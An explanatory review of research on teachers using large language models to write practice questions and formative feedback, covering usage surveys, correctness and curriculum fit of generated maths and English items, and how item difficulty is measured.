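# Teachers' use of generative AI to write practice questions and formative feedback: accuracy, reliability and effects on learning

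## What teachers ask AI to write, and how its value can be judged

Teachers now use large language models to write practice questions and comments on students' unfinished work. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that writes a reply to a written request, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on LLMs.

Suppose a teacher asks an LLM for ten questions on adding fractions, with answers, for her class of ten-year-olds the next morning. She then pastes in thirty drafts of an essay on *Macbeth* from her class of fifteen-year-olds and asks for two or three comments on each, which the students will use to revise. The LLM returns both within minutes, neatly laid out and in good English, but she cannot tell from a quick look whether the questions and comments are any good.

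### What the model does with the request

An LLM writes its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for each possible next piece, based on the prompt and what it has written so far, and picks one. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, and developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it follows instructions. Newer models also write out intermediate working before they answer, and some can pass a calculation to a separate program. Because the choice of each word is usually partly random, the same prompt sent twice can produce two different worksheets.

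This procedure makes fluent text very likely but does not guarantee that the text is true. Suppose one of the ten questions says that Maya eats 2/3 of a pizza and her brother eats 1/2 of the same pizza, then asks how much they eat altogether. The wording is typical of a fraction problem and the answer supplied, 7/6, is correct arithmetic, but nobody can eat seven sixths of one pizza. Similarly, the comment "support this claim with a quotation" reads well beneath almost any student's paragraph, even one that has a quotation in its next line. Prompiengchai, Narreddy and Joordens (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Supporting Formative Assessment and Feedback Using Generative AI*, warn teachers that LLMs do not comprehend text as people do and work from patterns in their training data. What counts as comprehension is debatable, and current models make mistakes far less often than those of a few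 years ago, but the practical warning holds. Teachers can't assume that the sums in a clean worksheet from an LLM have been worked through, as they probably would have been if a colleague had written it.

Problems can also arise when teachers leave what they know out of the prompt. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop* (2026) followed teachers as they used ChatGPT to personalise 143 mathematics problems. The researchers recorded what the teachers said aloud as well as what they typed, because a remark that the class struggles with fractions might explain a change of numbers that would look arbitrary in the log. The model receives only what is typed. If a teacher asks only for ten fraction questions, the model will make plausible guesses about how old the students are, whether the denominators should differ and what the class got wrong last week.

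### Why practice and comments should help at all

Practice questions are meant to help students learn by answering them, and the scores count for little or nothing. Much of the case for them rests on retrieval practice, the finding that recalling material strengthens the memory of it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had university students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they could remember. The rereaders recalled slightly more after five minutes, but after a week they recalled 42% of the material, while those who had tested themselves recalled 56%. This result does not transfer directly to procedures such as adding fractions, though practising a procedure also shows which step a student cannot do. Both kinds of practice depend on sound questions and answers, because a student who checks her work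 against a wrong answer may end up practising the mistake.

Formative feedback means comments given during learning to help the student improve, as opposed to a final grade. Prompiengchai and colleagues take the usual account from the education researchers Paul Black and Dylan Wiliam, who say it helps people see where the learner is going, where the learner is now and how to close the gap. They also use John Hattie and Helen Timperley's distinction between levels of feedback. On a student's *Macbeth* essay, a task-level comment might point out that Lady Macbeth speaks the line the student gave to her husband. A process-level comment might advise choosing the quotation first and building the claim from it. A self-regulation comment might ask the student to underline, before handing in the essay, the sentence in each paragraph that answers the question. Prompiengchai and colleagues complain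 that studies of LLM feedback tend to measure accuracy and coherence and seldom separate these levels, so a comment can score well and still give the student little to use next time.

Feedback does not always help learners. In 1996, the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled decades of experiments and found that feedback improved performance on average but worsened it in more than a third of the comparisons. Judging feedback also requires choosing which performance to measure. If a student follows every comment on her *Macbeth* essay, her second draft will probably be better than her first, which is a revision gain. This does not imply a learning gain, which would appear in her next essay, written without help.

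### How common the two uses are

Teachers now commonly use AI to write questions, but their use of it to comment on students' work is harder to measure. The fullest figures for England come from Teacher Tapp, a survey app that asks more than 10,000 teachers three multiple-choice questions a day. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports answers to its questions on AI from November and December 2025, when between about 8,000 and 10,000 teachers responded. The results are weighted to match the national workforce. Among teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, 50% had used it to create quizzes, 45% to create test materials and 46% for marking. Only 12% of all teachers had never used AI, so about 44% of all teachers had used it to create quizzes.

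That is a count of teachers, so someone who has made two quizzes counts as much as someone who makes two a day. Only 14% of teachers said they had used AI to plan their most recent lesson, and nearly all of them had used it for only part of the planning. The marking figure needs even more caution, because Wespieser describes this use as more limited in depth, and because marking includes scoring finished tests, which is not formative feedback.

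Secondary teachers were more likely than average (64%) to make quizzes, and in science and the humanities about four in five did. Mathematics was the exception, which Wespieser suggests may be because mathematics departments already have specialist software and because LLMs calculate unreliably. The second reason fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026, but teachers may still distrust the calculations. Among teachers who did not use AI, 56% cited concerns about reliability and 35% thought it would save no time because they would have to check the output. Only 19% said they lacked confidence in learning to use it.

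Results in the United States are similar. An Ipsos poll with the broadcaster NPR (2026) found that 62% of school teachers had used AI for their work, and that 69% of those users had used it to create study guides, quizzes or classroom materials. Figures for regular use are lower. In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), 33% of teachers made worksheets with AI at least once a month, 25% made assessments and 16% used it to grade. *Emerging Patterns of GenAI Use in K-12 Science and Mathematics Education* (Esbenshade, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 979 mathematics and science teachers. About half had used generative AI, and of those, 62% had created assessments with it and 13% had automated any grading. The gap between that 13% and Teacher Tapp's 46% is probably due largely to wording, since a teacher can use AI for marking without automating it.

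Growth in teachers' use of AI seems to have slowed in the United States. RAND, a research organisation, found that a quarter of English, mathematics and science teachers used AI for planning or teaching in the 2023–2024 school year. By 2025, it put the use of AI for instructional tasks at 53%. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use then held steady over the year to November 2026. In England, use may still be rising. In the National Education Union's 2026 *State of education* survey, 76% of responding members used AI tools for day-to-day work, up from 53% a year earlier.

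Logs record what teachers typed, whereas surveys depend on what teachers remember and how they read the question. *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, by Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, examined over 150,000 prompts that more than 4,400 teachers sent to SchoolAI, an education platform, in October 2024. Just over half of the messages asked the system to produce something; one teacher wanted a paragraph on three chapters of *The Hobbit* that used eight words from a list. Another 31% asked for information or advice. By topic, about two messages in five concerned curriculum and content, while between 11% and 17% concerned assessment and feedback. Most exchanges had fewer than ten prompts, but those with the platform's essay-grading assistant were longer because teachers sent it at least one message per student.

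Assessment and feedback were far more common in a different set of logs. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Instructional Dialogue*, analysed some 13,000 conversations on another platform, Colleague AI, and found the theme in 46.9% of them. Most of the gap may come from how the two teams counted. Leiva and colleagues gave each message a single topic, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed several labels and counted a whole conversation if the theme came up anywhere in it. Both teams used an LLM to assign the labels, and even people find the categories hard to tell apart. When two trained coders independently labelled teachers' requests for Liu and colleagues, their agreement was 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Together, the two studies suggest that teachers often ask for this kind of material, usually while planning something else.

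### General chatbots and tools for teachers

Teachers in both countries use general chatbots much more than products built for schools. Esbenshade and colleagues found that 88% of the mathematics and science teachers who used AI had used ChatGPT, while 45% had used MagicSchool, the most popular education-specific tool. Wespieser says teachers prefer the general tools because they are flexible, easy to access and often bundled with the Microsoft or Google systems that schools already have.

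The technology behind general chatbots and education products is more similar than their marketing might suggest. At the time of the study by Leiva and colleagues, SchoolAI passed its users' requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also offer chatbots to the public. An education product can add instructions that the teacher never sees, forms that ask for the year group and topic, links to a curriculum, and terms for handling students' data. These additions may well improve a worksheet, particularly for a teacher who would otherwise type one line, but they are also easy to ignore. On SchoolAI, 74% of teachers used the all-purpose assistant at least once, while no specialised assistant was used by more than 12%.

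Heavy users behave somewhat differently. *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using MagicSchool* (2026), from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, covers about 87,000 teachers in the top 5% of the platform's users. The general assistant was the most used tool but accounted for only about 18% of conversations, with the rest spread across more than 80 other tools. Middle and high school teachers leaned towards tools for instructional materials, feedback and assessment. A test of ChatGPT with a one-line prompt therefore reflects a common way of working, but not the only one. Testing a specialised product measures the combined performance of the model and whatever the product adds to it.

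### What would count as evidence

None of these figures is evidence that the material helps students. Teachers who keep using AI presumably find it useful, but they most directly see their own workload and how the material looks. Finding out whether students learn more requires comparing their results with those of students who used other material, and expressing the difference in a way that can be compared across tests.

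The usual form is the effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Suppose students who practised on AI-written fraction questions average 66 out of 100 on a later test, students who practised from the textbook average 62, and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread, is 20. Then

effect size = (66 − 62) / 20 = 0.2 SD.

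If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile of the textbook group to about the 58th. On a test with an SD of 8, where scores are closer together, the same four points would give an effect size of 0.5. For programmes tried in real schools and measured on standardised tests, the education economist Matthew Kraft proposed in 2020 that effects of 0.2 or more should count as large and those below 0.05 as small. Effects tend to be larger on tests that researchers write to match their own materials.

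The value of an effect size depends on the comparison behind it. If the fractions class scores 52 in September and 61 in November, the AI-written questions may have helped, but children generally improve after two months of teaching anyway. Comparing teachers who use AI with teachers who do not can also mislead, because keen, well-organised teachers might try new software first and get better results with or without it. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026) linked teachers' use of the Colleague AI platform in Washington State to the test scores of 12,005 students. Three hours of use by a teacher was associated with reading scores 0.025 SD higher by the middle of the year, after adjustment for earlier scores and student characteristics, but there was no detectable association in mathematics. On the test in the example above, 0.025 SD is half a point. The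 authors, some of whom work for Colleague AI, call the result an encouraging early signal, but they also say that adoption was voluntary and that the teachers who took it up may differ from the others in ways that affect learning.

A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people, classes or schools to conditions by chance. If the districts had drawn lots among willing teachers and given half of them the platform in September and the rest in January, the two groups would have been about equally keen. With enough teachers, a later difference in scores could then be attributed to the platform. Even a large survey of opinions cannot support that conclusion. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reported on one of the first randomised trials in this field, which found that AI in teaching can undermine learning. High-quality causal studies of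 any kind are scarce. A review cited in SCALE Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* identified more than 800 relevant papers on AI in education but only 20 such studies of effects on students or educators.

Even a well-run trial can only show how AI-written practice compares with what the other group received. If that group got no practice, a gain may show only that practice works, which Roediger and Karpicke had already shown. Comparing AI-written questions with questions from a textbook or a competent colleague is a better test of what AI adds. If a trial finds no gain, that result alone doesn't show whether the questions were wrong, too easy, or sound but ignored.

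That requires looking at the material itself. Before the teacher sets the ten questions, she needs to know whether they are correct, test what the curriculum requires, and are at the right level for her class. For the thirty sets of comments, she needs to know whether each identifies what is actually wrong in the draft, and whether two similar drafts would receive similar advice whoever wrote them. She might also ask whether the model keeps producing the same few kinds of question and comment, and how many of these problems a busy teacher catches when she checks. The answers matter because they may affect whether students who work with this material learn more than they would have without it.

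## Whether a generated question is correct and fits the curriculum

A generated question can be wrong in several ways, and one that passes a first check may fail the next. Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025), in *EDUMATH*, had teachers judge mathematics word problems for US grades 3 to 5 (ages 8 to 11) on four tests:

- Solvability: a student can solve the problem from the information given, and it has one correct answer.
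- Accuracy: the worked solution reaches the right answer by correct steps that a student or teacher could follow.
- Educational appropriateness: a teacher would be comfortable giving the problem to a student of that age. It makes sense, suits a school and does not give the answer away.
- Standards alignment: the problem tests the curriculum statement it was written for, including any limits on the size of the numbers or the number of steps.

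The first three tests come from MATHWELL, a 2024 project by some of the same researchers, which generated word problems around students' interests without tying them to a curriculum. MATHWELL counted a solution as accurate if the final answer was right, while EDUMATH also requires the working to be readable.

Suppose an LLM writes, "A baker packs 250 bread rolls in bags of 12. How many bags is that?" Dividing gives 20.83. The baker can fill 20 bags, with 10 rolls left over, but needs 21 bags to hold every roll. A teacher could defend either number as the answer, so the question's solvability is doubtful, and a student marking her own work against the key might cross out a sensible answer. Asking how many bags the baker needs to hold all the rolls makes the answer 21. The LLM's solution can still be inaccurate, for example if it stops at 20.83. Even with a correct solution, the question would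 not fit Virginia's fourth-grade standard on division with remainders, which covers only one-digit divisors. Bags of 8 would fit the standard, and the answer would then be 32.

The failures that Christ and colleagues print fall into the same categories. One problem asks how much more flour Maria needs for all her batches of cookies but never gives the number of batches. Another shares 378 pencils equally among 14 classrooms and asks how many are left. The answer, 0, is right, but the solution repeats the division many times, with interjections of "Wait", and would confuse most nine-year-olds. A third asks what fraction of a permission slip each student must hand in, which makes no sense. The last, about arranging 24 boxes of 15 books into displays of 8, is sensible and correctly solved, but it requires division as well as multiplication, and the standard called only for multiplication.

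People also write questions that leave out necessary information. In one human-written problem from the collection the researchers started from, jawbreakers come in packages of 8, Sarah ate 20, and students must work out how many she has left. The listed answer is 4, which is right only if she bought exactly three packages.

### How often word problems pass

Christ and colleagues evaluated over 11,000 generated problems. Teachers judged 3,012 of them, written by Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. The researchers recruited 1,372 US teachers online. Two judged each problem, and a third joined if they disagreed. The first two teachers agreed on solvability for 90% of the problems, but on each of the other three tests for only 75% to 78%. They agreed about two thirds of the time on whether a problem passed all four. Just over half of the problems (1,552) passed, not counting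 those that the teachers accepted but a second model, Gemma 3 27B, rejected.

The disagreement affects how any pass rate can be interpreted, because two competent, careful teachers can disagree over whether the book-display problem is good multiplication practice. The teachers also spent only about two minutes on each problem.

The researchers used Gemma 3 27B as the judge to compare models. They gave each model eight good examples for the same standard before it wrote, which is much more help than a one-line prompt provides.

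| Model | Released | Problems judged | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 250 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 250 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 250 | 92.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 1,000 | 63.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 1,000 | 75.4% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 2025 | 1,000 | 87.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 2025 | 1,000 | 89.0% |
| EDUMATH 12B | 2025 | 1,000 | 85.9% |
| EDUMATH 30B | 2025 | 1,000 | 94.6% |

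The researchers built both EDUMATH models. EDUMATH 12B is Gemma 3 12B trained further on the teachers' judgements, with a filter that discards problems the teachers would probably have rejected. EDUMATH 30B is Qwen 3 30B with the same filter, which raised its pass rate by seven points. EDUMATH 30B's lead over the GPT models is about one standard error, which is too small to mean much. The judge, Gemma, is also imperfect. On a sample of 100 problems, two members of the team agreed with each other 76% of the time and with Gemma 75% of the time.

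Wrong answers account for a small part of the failures. The published percentages work out to 56 failures among the three GPT models' 750 problems. Two were unsolvable, 30 had faulty solutions and 24 missed the standard, usually by leaving out part of it. Only 13 of the faulty solutions, under 2% of all the problems, ended in a wrong answer. The other 17 faulty solutions reached the right answer through confusing or mistaken steps. All three models did worst on fractions, where 82% of GPT-4.5's problems passed.

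*From Memorization to Creation* (2026) similarly found that the models it tested wrote school mathematics questions that were almost always readable and answerable, but varied considerably in how much of the intended knowledge the questions covered. A teacher who checks only the calculations will therefore miss one of the most common faults. To catch it, she also has to compare the question with a precise curriculum statement.

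### Problems about students' interests

An LLM can rewrite a textbook problem to be about something a class likes. Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* that an interesting topic may hold a student's attention, and that a student who knows how a game works may find it easier to picture the situation in a problem about it. However, not every study of personalised problems has found a benefit, and a contrived story may lose both advantages.

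Christ and colleagues tested problems generated by EDUMATH 30B at two elementary schools. Each worksheet paired a generated problem with a human-written one, and teachers screened the worksheets before students used them. At one school, 82 fourth-graders did a worksheet a week for four weeks, with the generated problem on a topic chosen for the whole class, such as Superman collecting dog bones. They solved 71% of the generated problems and 68% of the human-written ones, and preferred the generated problem 64% of the time. At the other school, 12 students getting extra help in mathematics had problems tailored to them individually. They solved 68% of those and 74% of the human-written ones, and all but one preferred the generated problems.

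Neither difference in solving was statistically significant, and the difference at the second school amounts to a single worksheet. The preference is clearer, but the human-written problems were not tailored to students' interests. Students may have preferred the topic, such as Superman over recycling milk bottles, regardless of who wrote the problem. The study also did not test whether students learned more.

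Walkington and colleagues studied what eight seventh-grade teachers changed when they used a system built on GPT-4o, with automatic checks, to make 212 personalised problems for their own classes. The teachers accepted 166 problems unchanged and made 179 requests for changes to the other 46. Most often, in 48 requests, they adjusted the topic, for instance from pop to hip-hop. In 17 they changed people's names, often to those of students in the class, and in 16 they moved the story somewhere local. They clarified the mathematics or its vocabulary in 25 requests and changed the numbers in 16. They reported no mathematical errors in the final versions.

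The students were more critical. In 160 of 422 sets of comments, students described the topic as something they did not like or do, compared with 83 in which they described it as something they liked. Some students objected to Taylor Swift and others to *Call of Duty*. In six comments, students pointed out unrealistic details, such as making eight sushi rolls a minute.

Ikram, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems*, separate realism, meaning that the quantities and details are plausible for the topic, from authenticity, meaning that students of the intended age could relate to the situation. Generated problems fail on each of these more often than on arithmetic, probably because the original problem sets the numbers and the operation, and the teacher sets the topic, before the LLM looks for a situation that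 fits. There may be no situation within that topic where those numbers naturally occur. In one example, a problem about a pizza with a radius of 7 inches was moved to basketball and became one about a centre circle with the same radius. The geometry was still correct, but the circle was far too small for a basketball court.

Fixing the story can also damage the mathematics. Ikram and colleagues had GPT-5.2 personalise (−7) × (−1.1) for students who like the band Led Zeppelin. In one version, a fan writes down the two numbers and multiplies them, which keeps the mathematics but has nothing to do with the band. In another, a fan buys 7 stickers at $1.10 each, which is believable but no longer gives students practice in multiplying negative numbers.

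Teachers had this problem with earlier models as well. In *Use of Generative AI for Assessment Creation by High School Mathematics Teachers*, Grover, Grunge and colleagues followed 14 teachers who used a GPT-4 system in the 2023–2024 school year. One asked for creative contexts and got problems that did not match real uses of the mathematics. Another got the best results by specifying every aspect of the problem and letting the system vary only some of the numbers.

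### Generating, checking and revising

Several research teams now check draft questions automatically before teachers see them. In the system that Walkington and colleagues tested, the teacher picks an existing problem and a topic, and an LLM writes a draft. Four LLM checkers, each with its own instructions, then assess the draft's mathematics, realism, authenticity and reading level. If a checker fails the draft, it gives reasons, the LLM revises the draft, and the checks run again, for at most five rounds. The teacher then edits the result and decides whether to set it.

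Ikram and colleagues ran a similar process without teachers on 600 problems from ASSISTments, an online homework platform. Their mathematics checker solves each problem from scratch and compares it with the original. With GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, few first drafts failed that check, and almost none failed after one revision. Drafts failed most often on authenticity and realism. One revision substantially reduced those failures too, and later rounds helped less.

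Those counts come from the checkers themselves, so a revision could pass the checker without satisfying a reader. The researchers therefore asked three people with college-level mathematics to judge 45 of the first drafts. The checkers matched the majority verdict on 80% of the problems for readability, 67% for realism and 51% for authenticity, the last being about as good as a coin toss. The three people barely agreed with one another on authenticity either. The realism checker correctly rejected a problem in which a player throws 7.1 innings, because baseball counts innings in thirds, but the human judges passed it. A teacher who doesn't follow baseball would probably have missed the error too.

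*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter checks to mathematics questions for Grade 12, the last year of school in Vietnam. The LLM is given past exam questions of the same format and level, then drafts a question, an answer and a full solution. The same LLM, now instructed to act as a strict mathematics teacher, solves the question and checks the whole draft against the request. The draft must pass three times in a row. If it fails, it goes back for repair with an explanation, and the count restarts. The system allows up to three repairs.

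One printed example shows the process at work. The draft transformed the curve y = x³ into

h(x) = −x³/16 + 1

and asked where the tangent has a slope of −3. Its answer was 0.5. The verifier found the derivative, h′(x) = −3x²/16, and set it equal to −3. That gives x² = 16, so x is 4 or −4. The next draft gave only −4 as the answer, and the verifier rejected it because 4 was also correct. The LLM then added the condition x < 0 to the question, which leaves −4 as the single answer, and the item passed its three checks. The first repair dealt with a wrong answer. The last one dealt with a question that had two right answers, as the bread-roll question does.

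Nguyen and colleagues tested two small open models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. With each, the system accepted drafts for 47 of 50 requests. Mathematics educators reviewed 83 items without knowing which model had written them. They rated about 95% correct and a similar share aligned with the curriculum, but judged only about 56% ready to use, which also required good marks for level and clarity. Of the 32 faults they marked, 14 were invalid problem statements, which might leave out a condition or describe something impossible, and two were wrong answers. The researchers did not test the models without the checks, so the study cannot show how much the checks improved the items.

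The reviewers could also miss errors. One multiple-choice item asks for the equation of a plane and gives 5x − 2y − 3z = 0 as option A, the key. Option C, −5x + 2y + 3z = 0, is the same plane with the signs reversed, so both are correct. Two reviewers rated the item mathematically correct but failed it for its presentation. A sample draft on integration has the same fault, with e² − 1 as one option and an unevaluated expression equal to e² − 1 as another. To catch this, a reviewer has to work through the distractors (the options meant to be wrong) as well as the key.

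### Answer keys in English

In English, the answer key is more often open to argument. Suppose a quiz on *Macbeth* includes the line "We will proceed no further in this business", and students must complete the sentence "Macbeth feels ____ about killing Duncan." The answer in the key is "guilty", but "afraid", "uneasy" and "reluctant" are all defensible. Grammar questions are less open to argument, but they can also have more than one correct answer. For example, "The team ____ ready" takes "is" in American English, while British English also allows "are".

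Multiple choice avoids much of this, because the correct answer only has to be better than three other options that the LLM also wrote, while a fill-in-the-blank key has to list every answer that a fair teacher would accept. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 9,074 English items for grades 1 to 12, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to match 755 curriculum standards. The model drafted each item and then looked for flaws in its own draft. For a fill-in item, it put each answer from the key into the blank, proposed other words that an expert might write, and checked whether the rest of the passage gave the answer away. A commercial AI evaluator passed 99.1% of the multiple-choice items and 96.5% of the fill-in items.

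Three models from other companies passed a smaller share of items when the researchers gave them 100 of each type without showing them the first verdict. All three accepted at least 96% of the multiple-choice items. For the fill-in items, Qwen3-235B accepted 99%, GPT-5.1 87% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67%. When GPT-5.1 and Gemini rejected a fill-in item that the commercial evaluator had passed, the main reason they gave was an incomplete answer key. No teacher reviewed the items and no student answered them, so the true fault rate is unknown. Every model accepted more multiple-choice items than fill-in items, so this gap is better established than either pass rate, although for Qwen it was only one percentage point.

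The choice of model also mattered more for fill-in items. Of the Grade 12 items written under the same rules, the commercial evaluator passed 96.7% of those from Claude Opus 4.6, 90.2% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.8% from GPT-5.4. *DIY-MKG*, a 2025 test of 300 vocabulary questions in Spanish, Korean and Japanese, also found that multiple-choice items were almost always correct, while the faulty fill-in items were usually too ambiguous to answer.

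Incomplete answer keys are hard to catch on review. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues report that faulty keys in the same body of English items left out acceptable answers about ten times as often as they included wrong ones. That ratio is rough because it relies on AI verdicts, and a small audit by hand in the group's other paper found the two kinds of error much closer in frequency. Omissions are still likely to survive review, because a reviewer can see a wrong word in the key but has to think of a missing one herself. When the researchers planted both kinds of error, LLMs detected the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the omissions. A teacher can get round the problem by treating the key as a set of examples and accepting any other answer that fits, but software that marks by matching words can't do this.

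Reading-comprehension questions should also require the student to read the text. "Why did Tom put on his coat before going out into the snow?" can be answered without reading the story. One way to check for this is to answer the questions with the text and then without it. Tyndall, Gayheart and colleagues (2025) did this in *Impact of retrieval augmented generation and large language model complexity*, using two older GPT models and exams generated from an undergraduate textbook. The models scored significantly higher when they had the book. Using an LLM this way would work badly for *Macbeth*, because the play appears many times in its training data, while a fifteen-year-old may never have read it. A student who has not yet read the passage would be a better judge.

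The opposite fault is an answer key that the text does not support. Human raters in *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found this in generated questions on Portuguese stories, along with questions that had several valid answers. They also found that some human-written questions could not be answered properly. *An overview of artificial intelligence in computer-assisted language learning* (2025) describes a system that generates passages and questions for middle-school learners of English in China. Its material was sometimes better than existing human-written material.

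### What stronger models have and have not fixed

The best models now rarely make plain errors in school mathematics. GPT-4o and its successors gave wrong final answers in under 2% of the EDUMATH problems, and GPT-5.2 seldom failed the solvability check. The models available at the end of 2026 are even stronger. Small models that a school might run on its own computers, such as Gemma 3 12B, have been much less reliable.

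Answer keys for open-ended questions may improve more slowly. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* compared how well LLMs judge whether a word belongs to a set with how well they list the whole set. For sets defined by a mechanical rule, such as words with a double letter, GPT-5.1 did almost equally well at both once it could reason before answering. English has no such rule for which words could fill a blank. The models that wrote the English items for Chen and colleagues were already using extended reasoning.

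Other faults arise because the LLM can use only the information in the teacher's prompt. The teacher can include the exact wording of the standard, and she can check whether a sensible student could give a different answer to each question. For the bread rolls question, this check takes a few seconds and finds a fault that checking the division would miss.

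## Whether a generated question is at the right level

A question can be correct and fit the curriculum but still be of little use to a particular class. Suppose the teacher's ten fraction questions include 1/5 + 2/5, and all thirty children get it right. They may benefit slightly from the practice, but the teacher learns nothing about who needs help. A question that nobody can start is no more useful to the children or the teacher.

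Weak distractors can make a multiple-choice question too easy. *From Model to Classroom*, the study of questions on Portuguese stories, includes a generated question about how a little pink elephant felt when he saw a flower wither. The options are relaxed, distressed, happy and indifferent. A child could probably guess the correct answer, "distressed", without reading the story, because the other three are unlikely reactions to a dying flower.

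### Difficulty and discrimination

The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of students who get a question wrong. That share depends on who answers, so a teacher can't directly compare a figure from a strong class with one from a weak class. Item response theory, a set of statistical models that test developers use, gets round this by estimating the students' abilities and the items' properties together. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a student answers an item correctly:

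P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the student's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- b is the item's difficulty: the ability at which a student has an even chance of getting it right.
- a is the item's discrimination: how sharply the chance of success rises with ability around that point.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

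The AI-written items in the field study described below had averages of a = 1.3 and b = −0.45. For a student of average ability, θ = 0, the model gives

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.3 × 0.45)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.585)) ≈ 0.64.

A student with ability θ = −1 has about a 33% chance of answering correctly, and one with θ = 1 about 87%. If the question's discrimination, a, were only 0.3, those chances would be 46% and 61%, and a right answer would be much weaker evidence that a student had understood the topic.

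The model does not account for guessing. It gives a very weak student (θ = −3) about a 4% chance of answering this item correctly, although a student choosing at random among four options would be right 25% of the time.

### AI-written exams in 91 college classes

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written questions on students at dozens of US colleges. OpenAI's o3-mini model wrote a ten-question multiple-choice exam for each course, using a prompt that contained the course description, the syllabus and past homework or exams. As examples of good quality, the prompt also included five statistics questions from Advanced Placement (AP), a US programme of college-level courses and exams for high-school students.

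The LLM wrote one question at a time. The same LLM, with different instructions, then acted as a judge and either kept or removed the question. It was told to remove questions that strayed from the course, repeated a concept or only required students to plug numbers into a formula. One rejected question asked which mistake would get a biochemistry report returned ungraded. The program added early verdicts to the prompt as examples, up to five good and five bad, and repeated the process until the judge had kept twenty questions. The judge then checked the answers again and ranked the questions by difficulty. The researchers used the hardest ten for the exam because the questions had seemed rather easy in informal checks.

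For comparison, students in 20 statistics classes answered questions from a 2012 AP practice exam. For each class, the LLM picked ten of 24 questions, favouring harder ones that suited the course. All 1,686 students had taken the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of term, so the researchers could place both groups on one ability scale.

| | AI-written questions | AP statistics questions |
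|---|---|---|
| Classes | 71 | 20 |
| Students | 1,208 | 478 |
| Answers correct | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty (b) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (a) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The AI-written questions were clearly easier than the professionally written ones. They were also slightly better at separating stronger from weaker students, but the estimated difference in discrimination was only 0.09 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.25), so the two sets may be equally good at this. Matching professionally written questions on discrimination is still a strong result for an automatic process using a model that is now old.

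The process was less successful at matching a chosen difficulty. The prompt specified exams on which the average student would score around 50%, but students scored 60%, even though the researchers had kept only the hardest questions.

Isley and colleagues did not assign the two kinds of exam at random. Only statistics classes took the AP questions, so differences between the questions are mixed up with differences between subjects and students. The common scale also assumes that students' ability stayed the same from the start of term to the end.

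The results for individual questions are less reliable than the averages. About 17 students per class took each AI exam, while each AP question had around 200 answers. When there are few answers, the statistical method pulls the estimate for each question towards the overall average. No AI-written question had low estimated discrimination, compared with 2 of the 24 AP questions, but the method could have made some weak AI-written questions look closer to average.

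The results from these exams also may not apply to worksheets for ten-year-olds, because the students were in college, every question was multiple choice, and an exam has a different purpose from practice. In the two-parameter model, the information an item gives about a student is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the student's chance of answering correctly. This is highest when P is 50% and falls to about a fifth of its peak when P is 95%. Children practising a new procedure may need to succeed far more than half the time, so a question that works well in an exam can discourage them in practice.

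In the Portuguese study, 284 primary pupils answered 124 questions that remained after experts had removed flawed ones. People had written 33 of these, and three AI methods had generated the rest. Pupils got between 77% and 80% right on average for every source, so both the human and AI questions were fairly easy. To measure discrimination, or how well the questions separated stronger pupils from weaker ones, the researchers subtracted the success rate of the weakest 27% of pupils from that of the strongest 27%. The average gap was 0.41 for human-written questions and 0.34 for the weakest AI method. None of the differences between sources was statistically significant, so the AI questions that passed screening worked about as well as the human ones.

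### Asking for easy, medium and hard versions

Teachers often want easy, medium and hard versions of a worksheet, and an LLM will readily label questions this way. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, checked such labels against 7,888 answers from students in two data science courses. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite wrote the questions in sets of six, two at each level, and the instructors used 311 of them in lectures. The correlation between the label and the actual difficulty was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking.

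Questions labelled "hard" were longer and more often contained numbers. The labels also correlated at 0.90 with the level the LLM gave each question in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that ranks tasks from recalling facts up to analysing and creating. But the kind of thinking a question calls for is a poor guide to how many students will get it right. "What title does Macbeth hold when the play begins?" only requires recall, but many fifteen-year-olds will answer Thane of Cawdor instead of Thane of Glamis. They may do better on an analytical question about his guilt if the class discussed it yesterday.

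The 0.06 probably understates how well the labels predict difficulty, because about 70% of the questions were so easy that nobody got them wrong, which left little variation to predict. But having so many easy questions is itself a failure for a teacher who wanted a range of levels.

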